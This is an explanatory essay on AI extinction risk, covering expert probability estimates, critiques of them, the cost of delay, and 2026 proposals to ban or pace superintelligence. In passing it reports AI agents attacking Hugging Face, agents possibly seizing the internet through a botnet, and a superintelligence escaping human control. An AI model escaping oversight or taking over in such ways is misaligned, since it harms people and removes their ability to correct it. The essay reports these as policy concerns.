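| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
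| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | At least 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel prizewinner | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Joseph Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | More than 10% (2022) |
| David Thorstad | The same | By 2070 | 0.00002% (2021) |

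*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a news report for Williams's figure. The figure applies only if nobody intervenes, so his overall estimate could be much lower if he expects governments to act.

Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Nanda called his own figure absurdly high, and said he would leave his job if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and admits that they are not representative, partly because so many work on safety. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her too, since an AI company pays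 her.

Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that studies whether AI systems will do what people intend. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and thought the risk from current models was low. He was concerned that researchers had no plan for making a superintelligence safe and were not clearly on course to find one. A summary in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed his "within the next decade" to "this decade", which a reader could take to mean before 2030.

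Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's models possible, was the most open about how little basis there is for the number. He agreed on the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.

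Others prefer not to give a number. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Yudkowsky doesn't give a percentage because he considers disaster the expected result of building superintelligence with current methods. LeCun, at the other extreme, dismisses an unstoppable takeover as overblown. Averaging the available numbers would leave out people at both extremes and give extra weight to those who enjoy making forecasts.

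### Whether the numbers are worth having

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2024 that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters and calculating orbits, but AI researchers have no past catastrophes to count and no tested theory of how one would happen, so they have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that knowing how to build AI gives someone special insight into how it will affect civilisation. Grace and colleagues agree that being an expert in AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting.

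A forecaster's good record on other questions isn't much help either. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and all her estimates are right, there is still about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them happens. So if none does, her record barely helps us tell whether the true chances were 1% or one in a million. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about elections, wars and prices, where such tiny probabilities seldom matter.

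This is a strong objection to treating 5% or 10% as a measurement. It applies equally to Thorstad's 0.00002% and to any confident claim that the danger is negligible.

Grace had already responded to this kind of criticism in October 2025. She wrote that policy decisions depend on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. A government that lets companies build more powerful systems is acting as if the benefits outweigh the danger, even if it refuses to name a probability. She would rather have the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

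Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a number with no method behind it isn't one. They are right that a median from a survey is a poor reason to close a laboratory. But even if every percentage in the surveys is badly wrong, the thousands of answers show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. Grace herself thinks that such rough estimates more often call for urgent study of the danger than for action based on the exact figures.

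## Whether to act now

A 10% chance of catastrophe is not enough to determine whether governments should ban superintelligence, fund more research or do nothing. The choice also depends on whether the available measures would work, what they would cost and what people would lose by waiting. By December 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted common limits on AI development, while President Trump refused to slow it down.

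### Reasons not to wait

People who think the danger is pressing argue that a government that slows AI down for no good reason can lift its rules later and let development resume, but if it does nothing and people permanently lose control of machines, it can't correct the mistake. This contrast is slightly overstated, because delay also does permanent harm to patients who die waiting for a new treatment, and agencies rarely give up powers once they have them. But a society that delayed by mistake could still notice the mistake and correct it.

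The uncertain date is another reason to start early. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that researchers disagreed widely about when human-level machines would arrive, and concluded that it was prudent to start some research on the danger immediately. Suppose superintelligence will arrive within twenty years, with a 5% chance of arriving in each year, and safeguards take six years to develop. If work starts today, there is a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives before the safeguards are ready. Waiting four years raises that to 50%.

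This reasoning assumes that people can develop safeguards before they have seen the machines. In 2023 an open letter asked companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that such proposals made little sense at the time because the models could not yet act or deceive coherently. He compares studying their dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, someone whose estimate of the danger never changed could reasonably have considered a slowdown premature in 2023 and urgent in 2026.

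Waiting for proof is also risky, because no test can show that a machine is able to overpower people until such a machine exists. Amodei argues from the July attack on Hugging Face that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months a group of them could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. People will be able to check that forecast by September 2027.

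Laws also take time to pass. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

### Eight hundred thousand lives

About eight billion people are alive, so even a small reduction in the danger can look very valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction, and a measure removes a hundredth of that danger, lowering the chance from 1% to 0.99%. The expected saving is

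8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 800,000 lives.

This is an average over all possible outcomes. The measure would almost certainly save nobody, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone.

| Chance of extinction | Effect of the measure on that chance | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Cuts it by a hundredth | 800,000 |
| 10% | Cuts it by a hundredth | 8 million |
| 1% | Cuts it by a tenth | 8 million |
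| 10% | Cuts it by a thousandth | 800,000 |
| 10% | None | 0 |
| 1% | Raises it by a hundredth | −800,000 |

Most of the public argument is about the chance of extinction, but whether to act depends just as much on how far a proposed measure would reduce that chance. Someone who puts the danger at 10% should value a measure no more than someone who puts it at 1% but thinks the measure is ten times as effective. A measure can also do harm. For example, a slowdown that applied only to the most careful companies could give the lead to careless ones.

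A serious objection to this arithmetic is that it would justify acting on any invented danger. Suppose a stranger claims that a demon will kill everyone unless the government pays him $1 million. If officials think his story has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, paying him saves an expected 8,000 lives at $125 each, which is cheaper than almost any health programme. Counting future generations makes the payment look even better.

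One reply is that a second stranger could claim the demon will strike if anyone does pay. With no evidence for either story, officials have no reason to think paying helps. The danger from AI is different, because companies are trying to build superintelligent machines and have already failed to contain some of their models. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics who want to set the danger aside, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

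But evidence that a danger is real does not show that a particular remedy reduces it. Nobody has measured whether a six-month pause would lower the chance of extinction, or by how much. The objection about the demon is therefore weak against the claim that AI is dangerous, but much stronger against precise claims about how many lives a given law would save.

### The price of delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, more people would die if AI were delayed. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, they would save six million lives a year. A measure that postponed all these treatments by seven weeks would then lead to about 800,000 deaths, as many as the measure in the example was expected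 to prevent.

On these assumptions, a one-year delay would result in six million deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points. That is less than a hundredth of a 10% risk but three-quarters of a 0.1% risk. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the required reduction would be five times as large.

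The assumption that a slowdown would postpone every treatment equally is probably too pessimistic. Researchers could keep using the models they already have, and clinical trials would take just as long with or without a slowdown. Even so, people who want a slowdown owe patients an estimate of how much it would harm them.

Regulation could also protect the companies that are already ahead. A $10 million audit costs 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 20% for one with revenue of $50 million. Legislators can avoid this by requiring audits only of companies that train the most expensive models. A limit on the pace of development makes this protection harder to avoid, because a company that cannot move faster than its rivals cannot catch up with them. Amodei acknowledges that his calls for regulation have brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company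 shapes the rules to suit itself.

Regulators who act early may also target the wrong technology. In 2023 and 2024, American and European officials defined the most dangerous models partly by how much computing power developers had used to train them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from the computing power it used while answering. A rule based only on training computing power would have missed part of the improvement. This is a reason to write rules that regulators can revise quickly, or to regulate abilities directly, though abilities are harder to measure.

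### Attention to present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* argued in an editorial that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The worry is that if legislators spend their time on extinction, they will have none left for biased hiring software, faked pornography or lost jobs.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The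 New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, but not less worried about AI's ability to cause immediate harm. In the February experiment, they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and the rating of its ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the June experiment, participants in every group still considered the immediate dangers more likely than the existential ones.

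One result suggests that warnings about extinction may distract people from immediate harms. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and the larger experiment in June found no such drop. Together, the results suggest that a few headlines do not make ordinary people care less about present harms.

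That leaves the worry about legislators mostly unanswered, because governments have limited money even though people can worry about two dangers at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. How much the two dangers compete for resources also depends on the policy. Incident reports and stronger liability would help with both present and future harms, while money for research on superintelligence might have gone to something else.

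Campaigners have a different reason to talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction had not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they had a practical interest in finding out which messages work.

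### From a ban to no brakes

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a poll that July, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did the following year. The statement was easy to sign because it did not commit anyone to a particular measure, and people have since divided over what to do.

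| Position | What its supporters would do now | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Ban the development of superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and the public wants it | Governments can agree where the line is and detect anyone who crosses it |
| Slower development | Put outside evaluators in companies and limit the pace of progress | Researchers can turn the extra time into better safeguards |
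| Resilience | Strengthen defences and oversight without a general slowdown | Defences improve as fast as the machines do |
| No brakes | Develop AI quickly, with voluntary checks | Companies restrain themselves, or the danger is small |

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this was a demand for a ban, not a temporary pause. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*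 (2025) quotes polling in which 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

MIRI also wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence worldwide. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American version, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules are in place, and create a new cabinet-level agency.

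Nobody has built a superintelligent machine, so a ban would in practice have to forbid something that comes before it. Inspectors could count advanced chips, because few factories make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit on chips would allow more capable models each year. MIRI's position makes sense if superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, since even an imperfect ban would then be better than none. For someone who thinks the danger is well below 1%, the same ban would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a small risk.

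In their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked for much less. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools would be for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. An employee could therefore sign the letter without believing that a slowdown was already necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures from these companies the day after the letter appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

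Amodei goes further in his September essay because he thinks the time to act has come. He proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so they can check whether the company keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. He says this would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with China, while continuing to deny it the best chips.

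The last two aims are hard to combine. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China has more reason to join an agreement that slows both sides than one that keeps it behind the United States. Amodei could reply that the American lead makes a slowdown possible, but this is unlikely to persuade the Chinese government.

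Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid a general slowdown and make society better able to withstand harm. Their 2025 essay recommends early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders, such as software companies that use AI to find flaws. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because a failure at any one of them would affect everyone. Many of these measures would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, so the demon objection does not apply to them. But resilience offers little protection against a harm from which nobody recovers, and the policy depends heavily on their view that sudden takeover is unlikely.

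The Trump administration has favoured moving quickly on AI. Fortune (2025) describes advisers such as David Sacks, then the president's AI and crypto czar, as advocates of rapid deployment and minimal regulation. According to TVW, Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI. He lets US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release only if the developers agree. After Amodei's essay, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and rejected a slowdown.

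That is true only if the winner can control the machine. Each side has good reason to want to be first if the other would use a controllable superintelligence to dominate it, but being first would gain them nothing if neither could control it. Trump has not ignored safety altogether. In September 2026 companies including Meta and Anthropic signed a White House accord, which NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* reports includes internal and external reviews of the technology. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine.

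### The pauses of 2026

Several companies slowed down without a law requiring it. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. Meta delayed its Muse model for months. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was postponing the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, until January 2027.

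These decisions show that a company can pause and survive, and why few pause for long. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, cites the competitive disadvantage of the company's September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI had to decide without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar precautions.

The pauses did not stop the release of new models. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian report, notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month its shares began trading on Nasdaq. Anthropic had warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, and it is now also accountable to shareholders.

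Six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, and Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. The value of the delay depends on what Anthropic does with it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that the company has moved some staff to safety and security and plans to move another hundred.

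### The limits proposed in November

TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports Wang's statement of 22 November 2026 that humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of machines that improve themselves without limits, or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and think only about making it safe.

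Reacting to Anthropic's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's Alexandr Wang reportedly said that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than that problem (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). But AI research also requires expensive experiments and judgement about what to try. His warning that superintelligence is near is better evidence of what a senior executive was willing to say in public than of how close the danger is.

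Wang was vague about the remedy. In a later post he pointed to a proposal by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that companies use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improvement. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian wanted companies to immediately stop training new frontier models and the United States to negotiate a halt with China.

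Eight days later Amodei and OpenAI each published something more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement and pace frontier development as a whole.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes Amodei as saying that an authority could extend this considerably. If each generation of models helps to build the next and takes a year, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about 15 months. If a generation took only 30 days, the same wait would stretch the cycle to 120 days,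 so there would be about three generations a year instead of twelve. The limit would therefore slow development most when machines were improving fastest.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. In the same example, this would still allow about eight generations a year. A company could also try to evade a legal limit by claiming that a new model was not much more capable than the last, so the rule would need a reliable test of ability.

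OpenAI's proposal has the same difficulty. It would limit how far AI may surpass people and require companies to prove that their safeguards are good enough before they cross each threshold. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they can monitor what their models are doing. OpenAI is trying to build superintelligent machines, but it concedes that even one with the right aims could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand.

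To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would repeat the mistake of the rules that looked only at training. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

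In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts they are strict enough. A company could write its risk report to satisfy the law and keep its real assessment elsewhere. He adds that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei mainly fears China getting ahead or thinks the benefits of AI are too great to postpone.

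Congress may soon have to choose among these proposals. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want a law on AI. Hinton thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Trump can veto any bill it passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so a binding federal limit before his term ends in January 2029 would need either his signature or the votes of many Republicans.
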